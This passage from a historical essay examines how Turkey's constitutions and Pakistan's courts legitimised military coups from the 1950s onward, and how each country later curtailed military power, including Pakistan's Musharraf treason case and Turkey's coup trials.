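In September 1971 parliament amended 35 articles of the constitution, making it easier to restrict basic rights in the name of national security and raising the standing of the National Security Council. The service commanders now sat on the council themselves instead of sending representatives. The council now "recommended" its views to the cabinet, whereas under the 1961 text it had passed them on as help. *Anayasal bir kurum olarak milli güvenlik kurulu*, a Turkish work on the council as a constitutional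 body, treats 1971 as the first of two increases in the council's authority.

Civilians could still refuse some of what the generals wanted. In 1973 Gürler, by then chief of the general staff, gave up his post to run for president. Parliament refused to elect him and chose Fahri Korutürk, a retired admiral.

### One guardian or several?

Most accounts of these years describe an army with one creed. İnce (2013), in *The Role of the Military in the Constitution-making Process*, writes that Turkish officers considered themselves guarantors of Kemalism, Atatürk's principles, which included secularism, modernisation and close ties to the West. They intervened when they believed that leftists, Islamists or Kurdish separatists threatened those principles. The thesis *A Comparative analysis of the 1960 and 1980 military interventions in Turkey* reaches a similar view by comparing the constitutions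 of 1961 and 1982. It argues that the texts differ greatly, but that in each case the army put guarding the state above everything else. This account also explains why Turkish generals kept giving power back, and İnce quotes the observation that Turkey never produced a Nasser or a Franco.

Esen disputes both the army's unity and the reason given for its withdrawals from power. Of the interventions carried out or planned between 1960 and 1971, only the 1971 memorandum came from the top of the chain of command. Smaller factions were behind the others. Some officers were anti-communist, friendly to NATO and close to right-wing politicians, while others wanted land reform and state-led growth and distrusted the United States. Esen argues that such splits led the army to give up power, as in 1961. The junta's moderates, who Esen adds were not necessarily democrats, had won with help from İnönü,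 who assured Gürsel that he would not compete with him for the presidency.

If the factions' shared creed could justify both a left-wing dictatorship on 9 March and a crackdown on the left a few weeks later, officers could not rely on it to decide what to do, and civilians could not use it to predict what the army would do next. This holds even if, as a defender of the standard account could argue, all the factions were loyal to the Republic and disagreed only about its needs. Esen accepts that they were loyal, but admits that the evidence has gaps. Nobody has established the Armed Forces Union's aims or whether it ever formally dissolved, and the plans of the 1971 plotters are known only in part.

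The standard account fits 1980 better. After the purges of 1971, a rigid and conservative version of Kemalism prevailed among the generals, and discipline tightened. Officers also had more to lose, because a mutual fund called OYAK had provided them with loans and extra pensions since 1961. OYAK grew into one of the country's largest conglomerates, with interests in cars, cement and insurance. By the late 1970s Turkey probably had something close to a united guardian, but repeated purges had only recently produced that unity.

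### The coup of 12 September 1980

Turkey had eleven governments between 1971 and 1980. Most were coalitions or minority cabinets that focused on staying in power while the 1973 oil shock and high inflation damaged the economy. Left-wing and right-wing militants fought for control of streets, campuses and neighbourhoods. In December 1978, right-wing mobs killed more than a hundred people in the city of Kahramanmaraş, most of them from the Alevi religious minority. By common estimates, political violence killed about 5,000 people in the last years of the decade. In 1980, parliament held more than a hundred rounds of voting without electing a president.

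In December 1979 General Kenan Evren, the chief of the general staff, and the service commanders sent President Korutürk a warning letter that told the parties to work together against terrorism and separatism. Early on 12 September 1980 they seized power. They dismissed Demirel, who was prime minister again, dissolved parliament and extended martial law to the whole country. The junta consisted of Evren and the commanders of the army, navy, air force and gendarmerie. It called itself the National Security Council, a name much like that of the constitutional body on which all of them except the gendarmerie commander already sat.

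In its first broadcast, the junta gave a legal basis for the coup. ASSAM, a think tank founded by a retired Turkish general, quotes the junta as having decided to fulfil the duty of protecting the Republic "given by the Internal Service Code", and to do so "within the chain of command and by order". Article 35 did not specify which soldiers could act on it, which was the matter Aydemir had raised, and with the second phrase the generals answered that only the high command could. ASSAM is a critic of such coups, but it is hard to dispute its comment that anyone who reads the laws ideologically can find a legal basis for one.

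Supporters of the 1980 coup argued that people were dying every day and the politicians could not stop it. Many Turks were relieved, because the killing fell sharply almost at once. Demirel later used this drop against the generals, asking why the bloodshed stopped on 12 September when the army, which was already enforcing martial law in about twenty provinces, could not stop it on the 11th. The generals answered that the politicians had denied them the powers they needed. Their critics suspect that they let the crisis grow until the public would welcome a coup. The drop in violence does not settle this, since a junta that can arrest anyone will usually keep order better than commanders who answer to a parliament. But it does show the weakness of letting one institution both fight an emergency and decide when the emergency justifies a change of government.

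The coup was more or less nonviolent only on its first morning. Middle East Forum's essay calls it nonviolent but also reports 138,000 arrests and 42,000 sentences. Other common totals are far higher, with as many as 650,000 people detained. Prisoners reported systematic torture. The state hanged about fifty people between 1980 and 1984. It hanged the first two, a left-wing and a right-wing militant, on the same night in October 1980, and Evren later defended such pairings as proof of impartiality. The junta also dissolved all the parties, put union leaders on trial and dismissed or transferred academics.

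### The constitution of 1982

This time the officers kept control of the drafting. An appointed Consultative Assembly prepared the text and the junta finalized it. The preamble to the *Constitution of the Republic of Turkey* (1982) describes both unelected bodies as the nation's "legitimate representatives".

On 7 November 1982 about 91 per cent of voters approved the new constitution. The junta had banned campaigning against the draft, and under Provisional Article 16 anyone who stayed away without a valid reason lost the right to vote or stand for office for five years. The same vote made Evren president for seven years, under Provisional Article 1. Provisional Article 2 turned the other four members of the junta into a Presidential Council, which for six years examined new laws on rights, secularism, security and martial law for him. During those six years, parliament also needed the votes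 of three quarters of its members to pass a constitutional amendment that Evren had sent back. Voters who only wanted elections again had to accept all of this, so the result is weak evidence of support for a permanent military role. Evren was popular, though, and might well have won a fair vote.

The permanent change was in Article 118, on the National Security Council. The council now consisted of the prime minister, three other ministers, the chief of the general staff and four commanders, with the president as chair. Even without counting President Evren, soldiers outnumbered ministers five to four. The cabinet had to give "priority consideration" to the council's decisions on measures "that it deems necessary" for the state's existence, the country's unity and the peace of society.

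That wording partly filled a gap in Article 35, because the law now had a body to judge danger. Commanders held half its seats. The cabinet could in theory give a decision "priority consideration" and still reject it, but ministers knew that the commanders on the council had removed the last government. Kars Kaynar, in *Political Activism of the National Security Council in Turkey After the Reforms*, argues that the council was advisory only in appearance and acted almost as a second executive beside the cabinet. In another article, Kars Kaynar compared it with the security councils of 31 countries to show how unusual its status was.

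*The Concept of National Security and The Legalization Process of The Concept* (2022) finds that "national security" first entered a Turkish constitution in 1961, and that the 1982 constitution extended it beyond defence as a ground for limiting rights. The cabinet had to consult the National Security Council before declaring martial law. Martial law commanders answered to the chief of the general staff, who also nominated candidates for the board that ran the universities. Courts could not review the decisions of the Supreme Military Council, which handled promotions and dismissals.

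Provisional Article 15, the amnesty clause, barred criminal, financial and legal claims over "any decisions or measures whatsoever" of the junta, its governments or the Consultative Assembly, and it protected every official who had carried them out. Its final paragraph barred anyone from challenging the junta's laws as unconstitutional, so the junta's rules on parties, unions and strikes could remain in force after it left power without review by the Constitutional Court. Although labelled provisional, the article had no expiry date and stayed in force until its repeal in 2010.

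Turkey elected a parliament in November 1983. The junta allowed only three parties to compete, and Evren made clear that he favoured the one led by a retired general, Turgut Sunalp. That party came last, and Turgut Özal's Motherland Party won a majority. Evren let Özal govern, but until 1989 civilians could hardly change the constitution without Evren's consent.

### How each intervention prepared the next

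The coup makers of 1960 justified themselves on the radio by the danger of fratricide, without citing a law. The generals of 1971 could cite one, and the junta of 1980 did so in its first broadcast. Protection from prosecution also grew. Provisional Article 15 reused much of the wording of the 1961 clause but covered more than three years of military government, up from a little over seven months. Eryilmaz, who was a lieutenant in the Turkish army when he wrote *Turkey in the Triangle of the 1950–1960 Era, the 1960 Military Coup*, concludes there that once the armed forces had entered politics, they could not get out until the start of the twenty-first century.

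The laws made a takeover easier and less risky for the high command, but they did not cause the coups by themselves. Officers overthrew Menderes before the new Internal Service Law existed, and Aydemir failed twice while it was in force. Under the laws, a general could tell his subordinates that they were carrying out a statutory duty, tell judges that the constitution recognised earlier takeovers, and expect an amnesty at the end. Officers could also see that the only coup makers Turkey executed between 1960 and 1983, Aydemir and his fellow officer Major Fethi Gürcan, had rebelled against their own commanders and lost.

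## 1958 to 2009: Pakistan's courts excuse the army's coups

Pakistan's army had no equivalent of Turkey's Article 35, so after each takeover it needed somebody else to declare the coup lawful. The Supreme Court usually did so. Pakistan's judges considered whether a coup was justified only after the army had acted, and they approved every coup they reviewed while the general behind it was still in power. They did this even though courts seem well suited to judging whether an emergency justifies extreme measures, because they hear evidence from both sides and have to give reasons.

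### The doctrine of necessity

In principle, the doctrine of necessity excuses an unlawful act only within limits. In *Syed Zafar Ali Shah versus General Pervez Musharraf* (2000), the Supreme Court of Pakistan listed five conditions: the necessity must be inevitable, the circumstances exceptional and no other remedy available, and the measures must be proportionate and temporary. Critics doubt that such conditions restrain anyone. Stavsky's *The Doctrine of State Necessity in Pakistan* opens with William Pitt's 1783 warning that necessity is "the argument of tyrants".

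The doctrine entered Pakistani law because of a civilian, Governor-General Ghulam Muhammad. In September 1954 the Constituent Assembly, which served as parliament while drafting a constitution, voted to transfer powers from him to the prime minister. In October he dissolved the assembly, saying it had lost the people's confidence. Its president, Tamizuddin Khan, sued and won in the chief court of Sindh.

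The Federal Court, which later became the Supreme Court, reversed that decision by four to one in 1955. Chief Justice Muhammad Munir held that the Sindh court had no power to hear the case, because the governor-general had never assented to the law granting that power. This let Munir avoid ruling on the dissolution. The assembly had believed since 1948 that its constitutional laws needed no assent. In his dissent, Justice Alvin Cornelius pointed out that the government and the courts had believed this too.

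Munir's ruling made many other laws void for the same reason, including some on which elections and court decisions depended. Ghulam Muhammad then asked the court how to fill the gap. Munir answered that Ghulam Muhammad could validate the laws himself until a new assembly dealt with them, since the state would otherwise break down. According to Herald's *Necessity as the mother of laws* (2015), Munir relied on an old legal maxim that necessity makes lawful what is otherwise unlawful, and on the Roman principle that the people's well-being is the supreme law.

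This first use of the doctrine was narrow. It kept existing laws in force for a short time and did not allow anyone to set a constitution aside. But Munir had largely created the emergency with his own earlier judgment, and the ruling benefited the man who had dissolved the assembly. Dawn's *Power to the people strongest* describes the affair as a fight between elected and unelected officials. It grants that the elected side could go too far and that the unelected side sometimes made sound decisions, but denies that both were legitimate.

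### *Dosso* (1958)

Pakistan's Supreme Court first approved a coup in a case that began with a murder in Baluchistan. An official had convicted two men, Dosso and Muhammad Khan, under a colonial law of 1901 that allowed people in frontier districts to be tried outside the ordinary courts. The Lex's *The State Vs Dosso & another* recounts that the High Court found this law violated the 1956 constitution's guarantee of equality. The government appealed, but President Mirza abolished the constitution before the Supreme Court ruled. The judges therefore had to decide whether the rights in it still existed.

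Munir, still chief justice, relied on a theory by the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen. Kelsen had argued that each law gets its validity from a higher one, up to the constitution. The constitution in turn rests on an assumption that people ought to obey it, which he called the basic norm, or *Grundnorm*. If a revolution succeeds and people obey the new rulers, anyone describing the legal system has to assume a new basic norm. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, Pakistan's Supreme Court was the first to use this theory to uphold a coup.

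Munir held that a successful coup was a recognised legal way of changing a constitution. Mirza's order after the coup kept the old laws in force but not the constitution's fundamental rights, so the convictions stood and the two men stayed in prison. Cornelius again disagreed with the reasoning because he thought some rights belong to people whether or not a constitution lists them.

Under Munir's test, a ruler was lawful if he had succeeded in taking power. The court applied it twenty days after the coup, which was early to judge whether the coup had succeeded. The generals removed Mirza on the evening of the ruling, and the test could not protect him because it made anyone who overthrew him lawful too.

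### *Asma Jilani* (1972)

The court did not overrule *Dosso* until 1972. General Yahya Khan, who had taken over from Ayub in 1969, had to resign in December 1971 after losing a war and the eastern half of the country. His civilian successor, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, kept martial law in force for four months with himself as its administrator. Bhutto's government held a politician, Malik Ghulam Jilani, and a newspaper editor, Altaf Gauhar, under one of Yahya's regulations, which allowed detention without trial or stated reasons. Jilani's daughter Asma, later famous as the human rights lawyer Asma Jahangir, and Gauhar's wife Zarina challenged the detentions. The High Courts dismissed their challenges because a 1969 order barred judges from questioning martial law.

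In the *Asma Jilani Case* (1972), Chief Justice Hamoodur Rahman of Pakistan's Supreme Court found that Munir had misread Kelsen. Kelsen wrote his theory for people who study law, and he never proposed that judges should treat the commands of whoever holds power as law. Munir had also relied on international law, which determines when states recognise each other but not who may lawfully govern within them.

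Hamoodur Rahman then examined how Yahya had come to power. In his letter of 24 March 1969, Ayub asked Yahya to restore order but did not appoint him president. Under the 1962 constitution, Ayub could only resign to the speaker of the assembly, who would then have acted as president until an election within 90 days. Yahya instead abolished the constitution, which, according to the judgment, an army commander "is bound by his oath to defend". There was also no necessity for this, since the courts had stayed open throughout and the troops had not needed to fire a shot.

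The court held that Yahya's rule had been illegal from the start and that the two detentions had no lawful basis. But it could not treat everything done since 1969 as void, because people had married, sold land and signed contracts under his laws. It therefore used necessity to "condone" some of his acts, which spared ordinary people trouble without making Yahya a lawful ruler. Justice Yaqub Ali added that a usurper should stand trial for high treason as soon as he loses control of the state's forces, because only this would deter others.

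By then Yahya had been out of power for four months. The court did rule against detentions by the sitting government, which took some courage, but Bhutto had already agreed to end martial law and did so the next day.

### The safeguards of 1973

The 1973 constitution was meant to prevent another coup. Article 6 made it high treason to abrogate or subvert the constitution by force or other unconstitutional means, or to help someone do so. A separate law set the penalty at death or life imprisonment. Every member of the armed forces had to swear to uphold the constitution and not to engage in "any political activities whatsoever". Judges swore to preserve, protect and defend the constitution.

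These rules were much clearer than Turkey's, and no officer could read them as permission to intervene. But a court could try someone for treason only if the federal government brought the case, and after a coup the army chief controlled the federal government. The oath was also weak, because no officer would enforce it against a commander whom the rest of the army obeyed. The rules therefore depended on judges refusing to recognise a coup and on a later government being willing to prosecute.

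### Zia's ninety days and *Nusrat Bhutto* (1977)

Bhutto's Pakistan People's Party won the March 1977 election by a wide margin. The opposition accused it of rigging the vote, and there was good evidence that officials had interfered in some constituencies. Protests lasted almost four months, and many people died. Bhutto put several cities under martial law. He offered a referendum and then new elections, but his talks with the opposition dragged on.

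On 5 July the army chief, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, arrested the leaders of both sides and declared martial law. He suspended the constitution instead of abolishing it, and promised elections within 90 days. Munir's *From Jinnah to Zia*, written in retirement, quotes Zia as saying that free elections in October were his "sole aim" and solemnly promising to keep to this schedule.

Large crowds greeted Bhutto when Zia released him, and he might well have won again. On 17 September soldiers detained him and ten other party leaders. His wife, Nusrat Bhutto, asked the Supreme Court to free them. She relied on *Asma Jilani* and argued that Zia had committed treason under Article 6. She also argued that the army had detained the leaders to keep their party out of the October election.

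The chief justice was now Yaqub Ali, who had written that usurpers should stand trial. When he agreed to hear her case, Zia forced him to retire at once by cancelling a constitutional amendment that had extended Yaqub Ali's term. Anwarul Haq replaced him. The remaining judges took a new oath that left out the promise to defend the constitution.

The court heard arguments from 20 September to 1 November. During the hearings Zia postponed the election indefinitely, and the month he had promised for it had passed when the court ruled on 10 November. In the Supreme Court of Pakistan's *Begum Nusrat Bhutto versus Chief of Army Staff and Federation of Pakistan* (1977), all nine judges nevertheless ruled against her. Anwarul Haq did not return to *Dosso*, agreeing that success alone could not make a coup lawful, but he held that Zia had only deviated from the constitution for a short time and a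 limited purpose. He reasoned that the government had lost its moral authority, the constitution offered no solution, and the army had stepped in to prevent bloodshed. He distinguished Zia from Yahya by the reasons for the takeover and by Zia's "solemn pledge" to hold elections.

Anwarul Haq then held that Zia could take any step that the constitution would have allowed, including amending it, and any step that promoted the good of the people, kept the state running or helped to bring about elections. This list closely followed one that Hamoodur Rahman had used in 1972 to decide which of Yahya's past acts to condone, but the court was now approving acts in advance for a ruler who still held power. Justice Nasim Hasan Shah wrote that under Islamic law, necessity permits only the bare minimum needed to save life. A power to amend the constitution seems to exceed the bare minimum needed to hold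 an election.

The court refused to set a date for the election and said only that it expected Zia to keep his word. It kept the power to review his acts but denied the prisoners relief because it found that he had lawfully suspended their fundamental rights. Justice Qaisar Khan agreed with the result, but because he thought the court now got its own authority from Zia's orders, could not hold Zia to his promises, and could judge the regime only after it had fallen.

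Later events supported Qaisar Khan's view of the court's position. The Supreme Court upheld Bhutto's murder conviction by four votes to three, and the state hanged him in April 1979. In 2024 the court concluded that he had not had a fair trial. In March 1981, while judges were still hearing challenges to martial law, Zia issued an order that ended their power to review it and made them take another oath. Anwarul Haq and several colleagues refused and lost their posts.

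Zia held an election in 1985 but banned parties from taking part. He would not lift martial law until the new parliament passed the Eighth Amendment, which validated everything he had done and let the president dismiss the elected government. He remained president and army chief until he died in a plane crash in August 1988, eleven years after promising to leave within 90 days.

### Musharraf and *Zafar Ali Shah* (2000)

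On 12 October 1999 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was flying home from Sri Lanka. The authorities refused to let his plane land in Karachi. Within hours soldiers seized the airport, the state television station and the prime minister's house, and Musharraf landed as the country's ruler. This coup was about who commanded the army. Musharraf called himself "chief executive" and did not use the words "martial law", but he suspended the constitution and the assemblies.

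Syed Zafar Ali Shah, a member of the suspended parliament, and others challenged the coup in the Supreme Court. On 25 January 2000, before the judges could decide, Musharraf ordered them to swear to follow his emergency orders. The chief justice and five other Supreme Court judges refused and lost their posts. The judges who stayed heard the case with newly promoted colleagues.

On 12 May, twelve judges of the Supreme Court of Pakistan unanimously approved the coup as a matter of state necessity. They were convinced that Sharif had tried to divide the army and that his success would have led to civil war. But they also cited corruption, low election turnout, unpaid bank loans of 356 billion rupees and a public debt as large as the national income. These were reasons to vote a government out, and none of them required soldiers to act on 12 October. The judges also cited politicians' insults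 to the judiciary and the tapping of judges' telephones, so they were partly ruling on their own quarrel with Sharif.

The judgment did set limits on Musharraf. It gave him three years from the day of the coup to hold elections, after the attorney-general told the court that updating the voter rolls alone would take two. He could amend the constitution only if it offered no other way to achieve his declared aims, and he could not alter its main features, such as federalism, parliamentary government and independent courts. The court also declared that nobody could remove judges except by the normal procedure, but it treated the recent removals as closed.

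Musharraf met the deadline with two days to spare, so the court's fixed date had more effect than Anwarul Haq's statement of hope in 1977. But his power to amend the constitution made the election much less risky for him. He first extended his presidency by five years in a referendum with no opponent, and then restored the president's power to dismiss parliament, which Sharif had repealed in 1997. The new parliament confirmed most of his changes in 2003. The Pakistan Lawyers Forum argued before the Supreme Court that these changes broke the limits set in 2000, but the judges rejected its petition.

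Dawn reported that a Justice Siddiqui thought the court had no right to give Musharraf the power to amend the constitution. The constitution requires amendments to go through parliament, and a court can only interpret that procedure. Although a general could suspend the constitution without any judge's help, he needed the court to make rewriting it look legal.

### The emergency of 2007 and the judgment of 2009

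By 2007 the Supreme Court under Chief Justice Iftikhar Chaudhry had become more willing to challenge the government. In March Musharraf suspended him. Lawyers across the country boycotted the courts and marched, and in July Chaudhry's colleagues reinstated him. That autumn eleven judges were hearing a claim that Musharraf could not run for president while he commanded the army.

On 3 November, before the judges could rule, Musharraf suspended the constitution again, this time acting as army chief while already head of state. He left parliament and the cabinet in place and acted only against the courts. The same day, seven Supreme Court judges ordered the government to stop and told all senior judges not to take the new oath, and court staff faxed the order around the country. According to Dawn's *Text of Supreme Court judgment* (2009), 61 senior judges, including 13 of the 18 on the Supreme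 Court, lost their posts because they refused the oath or were not offered it. All five judges of the Balochistan High Court took the oath.

Musharraf appointed Abdul Hameed Dogar as chief justice. Within three weeks Dogar's court had cancelled the order of 3 November, cleared Musharraf to be president and, in the Tikka Iqbal Khan case, approved the emergency as necessary. But Musharraf's opponents won the election of February 2008, and he resigned that August when they threatened to impeach him. The new government delayed reinstating Chaudhry until lawyers marched again in March 2009.

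On 31 July 2009, fourteen judges led by Chaudhry ruled that the emergency had been unconstitutional and that the *Tikka Iqbal* judgment was void. They held that Dogar had never lawfully been chief justice, so the judges appointed on his advice had to leave office. *Judicial Activism or Democratic Consolidation* reports that 110 judges lost their jobs at once. The court also added a rule to the judges' code of conduct making it misconduct to support anyone who takes power unconstitutionally.

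The ruling was less of a break with the past than it seemed. Chaudhry had taken Musharraf's oath in 2000 and was one of the twelve judges who approved Musharraf's first coup. In 2009 he ruled on his own removal, much as Dogar had ruled on his own appointment. The judges also protected the 2008 election with the Roman maxim that Munir had used in 1955, though this use was easier to defend because it preserved the voters' choice. Courting the Law's *How the Lawyers’ Movement Reshaped the SHCBA Verdict* adds that Chaudhry later took up an unprecedented number of cases on his own initiative, until people identified the court with him personally.

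### The amendment of 2010 and the treason case

Parliament had helped excuse earlier coups with the amendments of 1985 and 2003, but it did not protect Musharraf for his actions in 2007. In April 2010 it passed the Eighteenth Amendment, which barred every court, including the Supreme Court, from validating an act of high treason. The amendment also extended Article 6 to anyone who suspends the constitution or holds it "in abeyance", the wording that Zia and Musharraf had used to suggest that they were not destroying it. It declared Musharraf's emergency orders of 1999 unlawful, despite the Supreme Court's ruling in 2000.

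Musharraf's prosecution began only when a government was willing to pursue it. *Case Note on the Musharraf Case WP 71713 of 2019* (2020) dates its start to June 2013, when Sharif, whom Musharraf had overthrown, became prime minister again. A special court charged Musharraf in March 2014, but two years later the government let him leave for medical treatment abroad, and he never returned. On 17 December 2019 the court convicted him of high treason by two to one and sentenced him to death in his absence. Kureshi, in *To Convict a Dictator*, calls the verdict a dramatic development in a country where the military had mostly ruled with impunity.

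The conviction covered only the 2007 emergency, not the 1999 coup, as Development and Cooperation's *Ex-dictator sentenced to death* notes. A trial over the coup would have been awkward for the judges, because Article 6 also applies to those who help a coup, and the Supreme Court had approved that one.

In January 2020 the Lahore High Court ruled that the government had set up the special court unlawfully, which stopped the sentence from taking effect. Musharraf died in Dubai in February 2023, eleven months before the Supreme Court overturned the Lahore ruling and upheld his conviction. Yaqub Ali had wanted trials to deter others, but officers probably learned from this one that a retired general can leave the country. Pakistan has still never punished anyone for a successful coup, and the 27th Amendment of 2025 gave its top commanders new legal protection.

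### The judges' defence

The judges who approved coups had a serious argument. The News' *Justice or manipulation?* quotes Munir asking "who was to enforce" the court's orders if it had ruled against the governor-general in 1955. The judges of 2000 made the same case at greater length. They thought they could resign together, which would close the courts to everyone, dismiss the petitions and surrender completely, or accept what had happened and try to save "what institutional values remained to be saved".

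They were right that the courts couldn't enforce a ruling against the army. When a majority of the Supreme Court refused to go along with Musharraf in 2007, he ignored their order, replaced them and got approval from the new judges within weeks. The judges who refused his oath in 2000, or Zia's in 1981, never got their seats back, and no mass movement demanded their return. The court ruled against a general in 1972, but only after he had lost a war and left office.

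But the generals clearly thought the courts' approval was worth having, because both acted against judges who might have withheld it. Zia forced out one chief justice during the case, and in both 2000 and 2007 Musharraf removed judges before the court could rule against him. Approval helped the generals with civil servants, foreign governments and their own officers. It also gave both of them a power to amend the constitution that they could not convincingly have claimed for themselves.

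Approving the coups also did little to preserve the court's influence. The judges who ruled in 1977 kept their right of review for a little over three years, until Zia ended it when it became a nuisance. The judges who ruled in 2000 did better, because they got an election on time, but in 2007 Musharraf dismissed most of the Supreme Court. A detailed Supreme Court verdict that Dawn reported in 2010 concluded that Pakistan's history would have been different if judges had never taken the generals' oaths.

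That conclusion is probably too confident, because refusal worked in 2007 under unusual conditions. Lawyers were already organised after the March suspension, private television stations had covered their marches, and Musharraf was losing support and facing an election. Kureshi argues that the purge backfired because it set off a movement for democracy that helped push the regime out. The judges' refusal gave this movement a cause, but it took sixteen months of protest and an election to return them to the bench. A refusal in 1977, when many people welcomed Zia, might have achieved nothing for years.

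The judges in 2000 also left out an option the court had used in 1972. They could have recognised the military government's everyday acts, so that courts stayed open and contracts stayed valid, while refusing to call the coup lawful or let Musharraf change the constitution. He might have dismissed them for it, but a later court would have had no precedent to follow.

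## 1997 to 2025: Turkey's army loses the guardian role

### The Council brings down a government, 1997

In 1997 Turkey's commanders used their seats on the National Security Council to bring down Prime Minister Necmettin Erbakan. His Welfare Party, which wanted Islamic values to guide the country's modernisation, had come first in the 1995 election with 21 per cent of the vote. In June 1996 he became Turkey's first Islamist prime minister, in coalition with Tansu Çiller's secular True Path Party.

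*Erbakan on the Ropes* (Makovsky, 1997) lists what angered the generals. Erbakan boycotted a meeting where dozens of Islamist officers were due to be expelled, pursued defence cooperation with Iran, and invited some forty leaders of outlawed religious brotherhoods to dinner. In late January 1997 the Welfare Party mayor of Sincan, a town near Ankara, held a rally for Islamic law with the Iranian ambassador. A few days later the army drove tanks through the town.

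At a council meeting on 28 February, the commanders gave the government a list of demands. Göç (2025), in *Effects of the February 28, 1997 Postmodern Coup on Turkish Political Life*, counts 18. The commanders wanted ministers to enforce dress codes and the ban on brotherhoods, restrict religious schools and keep Islamists out of the civil service. Erbakan held out for several days and then signed. He could not meet the demands without acting against his own voters, so he stalled.

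Makovsky expected the generals to avoid an open coup and suggested that they might persuade some of Çiller's deputies to leave the coalition. Deputies did leave, while officers briefed judges and journalists on the Islamist threat. Erbakan resigned on 18 June, expecting Çiller to replace him. But President Demirel, whom the military had twice removed as prime minister, gave the job to her rival Mesut Yılmaz. The Constitutional Court banned Welfare in January 1998 and barred Erbakan from politics for five years. The European Court of Human Rights later upheld the ban, so the military was not alone in worrying about the party.

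Turks call this the "postmodern coup" because the Islamists lost power without troops on the streets, as MERIP's *The Malaise of Turkish Democracy* (1998) explains. Göç argues that the media did much to bring this about by frightening the public until many people wanted the army to step in. Makovsky also blamed secular politicians, who held about 70 per cent of the seats in parliament but could not unite. He thought many secularists had come to rely on the army to rescue them. Huntington had warned that guardians have this effect on civilians.

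Religious Turks suffered from the intervention for years. SETA's *Turkey*, an article from a think tank close to the present government, reports that tens of thousands of people had to leave school, lost public jobs or went to prison. But the intervention did not keep religious politicians out of power for long.

### The online memorandum of 2007

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, a former Istanbul mayor from the Welfare Party, helped found the Justice and Development Party (AKP) in 2001. The party called itself conservative rather than Islamist and won the 2002 election with 34 per cent of the vote. In April 2007 parliament had to choose a new president, and Erdoğan nominated his foreign minister, Abdullah Gül, whose wife wore a headscarf.

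Many secularists objected to the headscarf, but they also had a constitutional argument. The Congressional Research Service's *Turkey's 2007 Elections* (2007) explains that the president appointed the chief of the general staff, Constitutional Court judges and university rectors, and could veto laws. The AKP already controlled parliament and the cabinet, so with the presidency it could gradually take over the institutions that checked it. The AKP's defenders reasonably answered that an election was due in November and voters could restore the balance themselves.

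Parliament held the first round of voting on 27 April, and at 23:10 that night the General Staff posted a warning on its website. According to the English summary in Hürriyet's *General Staff issues warning* (2007), the army complained of events such as a Koran-reading competition on a national holiday, called itself "a party in these discussions" and promised to show its attitude if the need arose. General Yaşar Büyükanıt, the chief of the general staff, later told reporters that he had written the statement himself that Friday evening, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

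Earlier governments had resigned after such warnings, but Erdoğan's spokesman replied that the General Staff worked under the prime minister and should not criticise the government. On 1 May the Constitutional Court annulled the vote because an opposition boycott had kept attendance below two thirds of deputies. Erdoğan then called an early election for 22 July. OSCE/ODIHR's *Republic of Turkey Early Parliamentary Elections 22 July 2007* (2007), an international observer mission's report, concluded that voters had a genuine choice.

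The AKP's share of the vote rose to 46.5 per cent, but the party lost ten seats because another party also passed the 10 per cent threshold for entering parliament. In a survey that the Congressional Research Service cites, 85 per cent of AKP voters gave the economy as a reason for their vote, and about a third gave the unfair treatment of Gül. The backlash against the generals was therefore real but probably not the main cause of the victory. Parliament elected Gül president in August, and the commanders stayed away from his inauguration.

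The crisis also changed how Turkey chooses its president. Erdoğan responded to the court's ruling by proposing direct elections, which voters approved in a referendum that October. He won the first one in 2014. The generals had tried to keep his party out of the presidency, but they helped give the president a personal mandate from the voters.

### European reforms of the Council

Büyükanıt may have used a website because the National Security Council no longer suited his purpose. The European Union had accepted Turkey as a candidate in 1999 and expected civilian control of the army. In October 2001, a year before the AKP took office, parliament added ministers to the council, which gave civilians a majority. It also ended the cabinet's duty to give priority to the council's views.

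*La fonction publique militaire en droit turc* (Gürbüz 2023), a French thesis on Turkish military law, counts fourteen sets of constitutional and legal reforms between 2001 and 2006, six of them on civil-military relations. The most important was the seventh package, passed in 2003. According to a Washington Institute analysis, it made the National Security Council purely advisory and allowed a civilian to become its secretary-general, the official who ran its staff. The first civilian took that post in August 2004.

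Some officers objected. According to CSIS, an American think tank, General Tuncer Kılınç, then the secretary-general, sent the government a letter in 2003 warning against the sixth package, but ministers submitted the package to parliament anyway. But Gürbüz finds that the high command accepted the planned changes with little opposition. The generals were in an awkward position because they had always presented closer ties with Europe as Atatürk's goal.

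In 2004 the European Commission recommended opening membership talks, but said it needed more time to confirm that the reforms were irreversible. Sceptics suspected that the AKP wanted the talks mainly as protection from the army. This motive mattered little while membership looked possible, because outsiders were checking the results. But several European leaders publicly opposed Turkish membership, the talks stalled, and the EU had little influence over the later steps.

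### The end of the amnesty

On 12 September 2010, the thirtieth anniversary of Evren's coup, 58 per cent of voters approved a package of constitutional amendments. One repealed Provisional Article 15, which had protected the junta from prosecution. Others let courts review expulsions from the army and let civilian judges try officers for crimes against the state. The package also enlarged the Constitutional Court and the board that appointed and promoted judges, which gave the government and its allies a chance to fill the new seats. Voters had to accept or reject everything in a single vote, as they had in 1982.

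The trial of Kenan Evren and Tahsin Şahinkaya, the junta's last surviving members, began in Ankara in April 2012. In June 2014 the court sentenced both men to life imprisonment and demoted them to private. Evren, then 96, followed the proceedings by video from a military hospital. No Turkish court had previously convicted the leaders of a successful coup. Both men died in 2015 before the appeal court ruled, so their convictions never became final.

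Prosecutors also charged the generals of 1997. A court gave 21 of the defendants life sentences in 2018, and 14 of them went to prison in 2021 after losing their appeals. Erdoğan released seven in 2024 because of age and illness.

### Ergenekon and Sledgehammer

Two other sets of trials did far more to break the high command, and they relied partly on forged evidence. The AKP's partner in these trials was the Gülen movement, which followed Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States. The movement ran schools around the world and had many supporters in the Turkish police and courts. *Anti-populist Coups d'État in the 21st Century* (Baykan, Gürsoy and Ostiguy, 2021) describes the trials as the two allies' retaliation for the army's political statements.

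The Ergenekon investigation began in June 2007, when police found a crate of grenades in an Istanbul house. Prosecutors alleged that a secret network of officers, journalists, academics and criminals was planning murders and disorder to provoke a coup. In August 2013 a court acquitted 21 of the 275 defendants and sentenced İlker Başbuğ, chief of the general staff from 2008 to 2010, to life in prison.

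The Sledgehammer case began in January 2010, when the newspaper *Taraf* published what it said were 2003 army plans to bomb mosques and provoke a clash with Greece as a pretext for a takeover. In September 2012 a court convicted more than 300 of the 365 defendants, nearly all of them serving or retired officers. It sentenced General Çetin Doğan and the former heads of the navy and air force to twenty years each.

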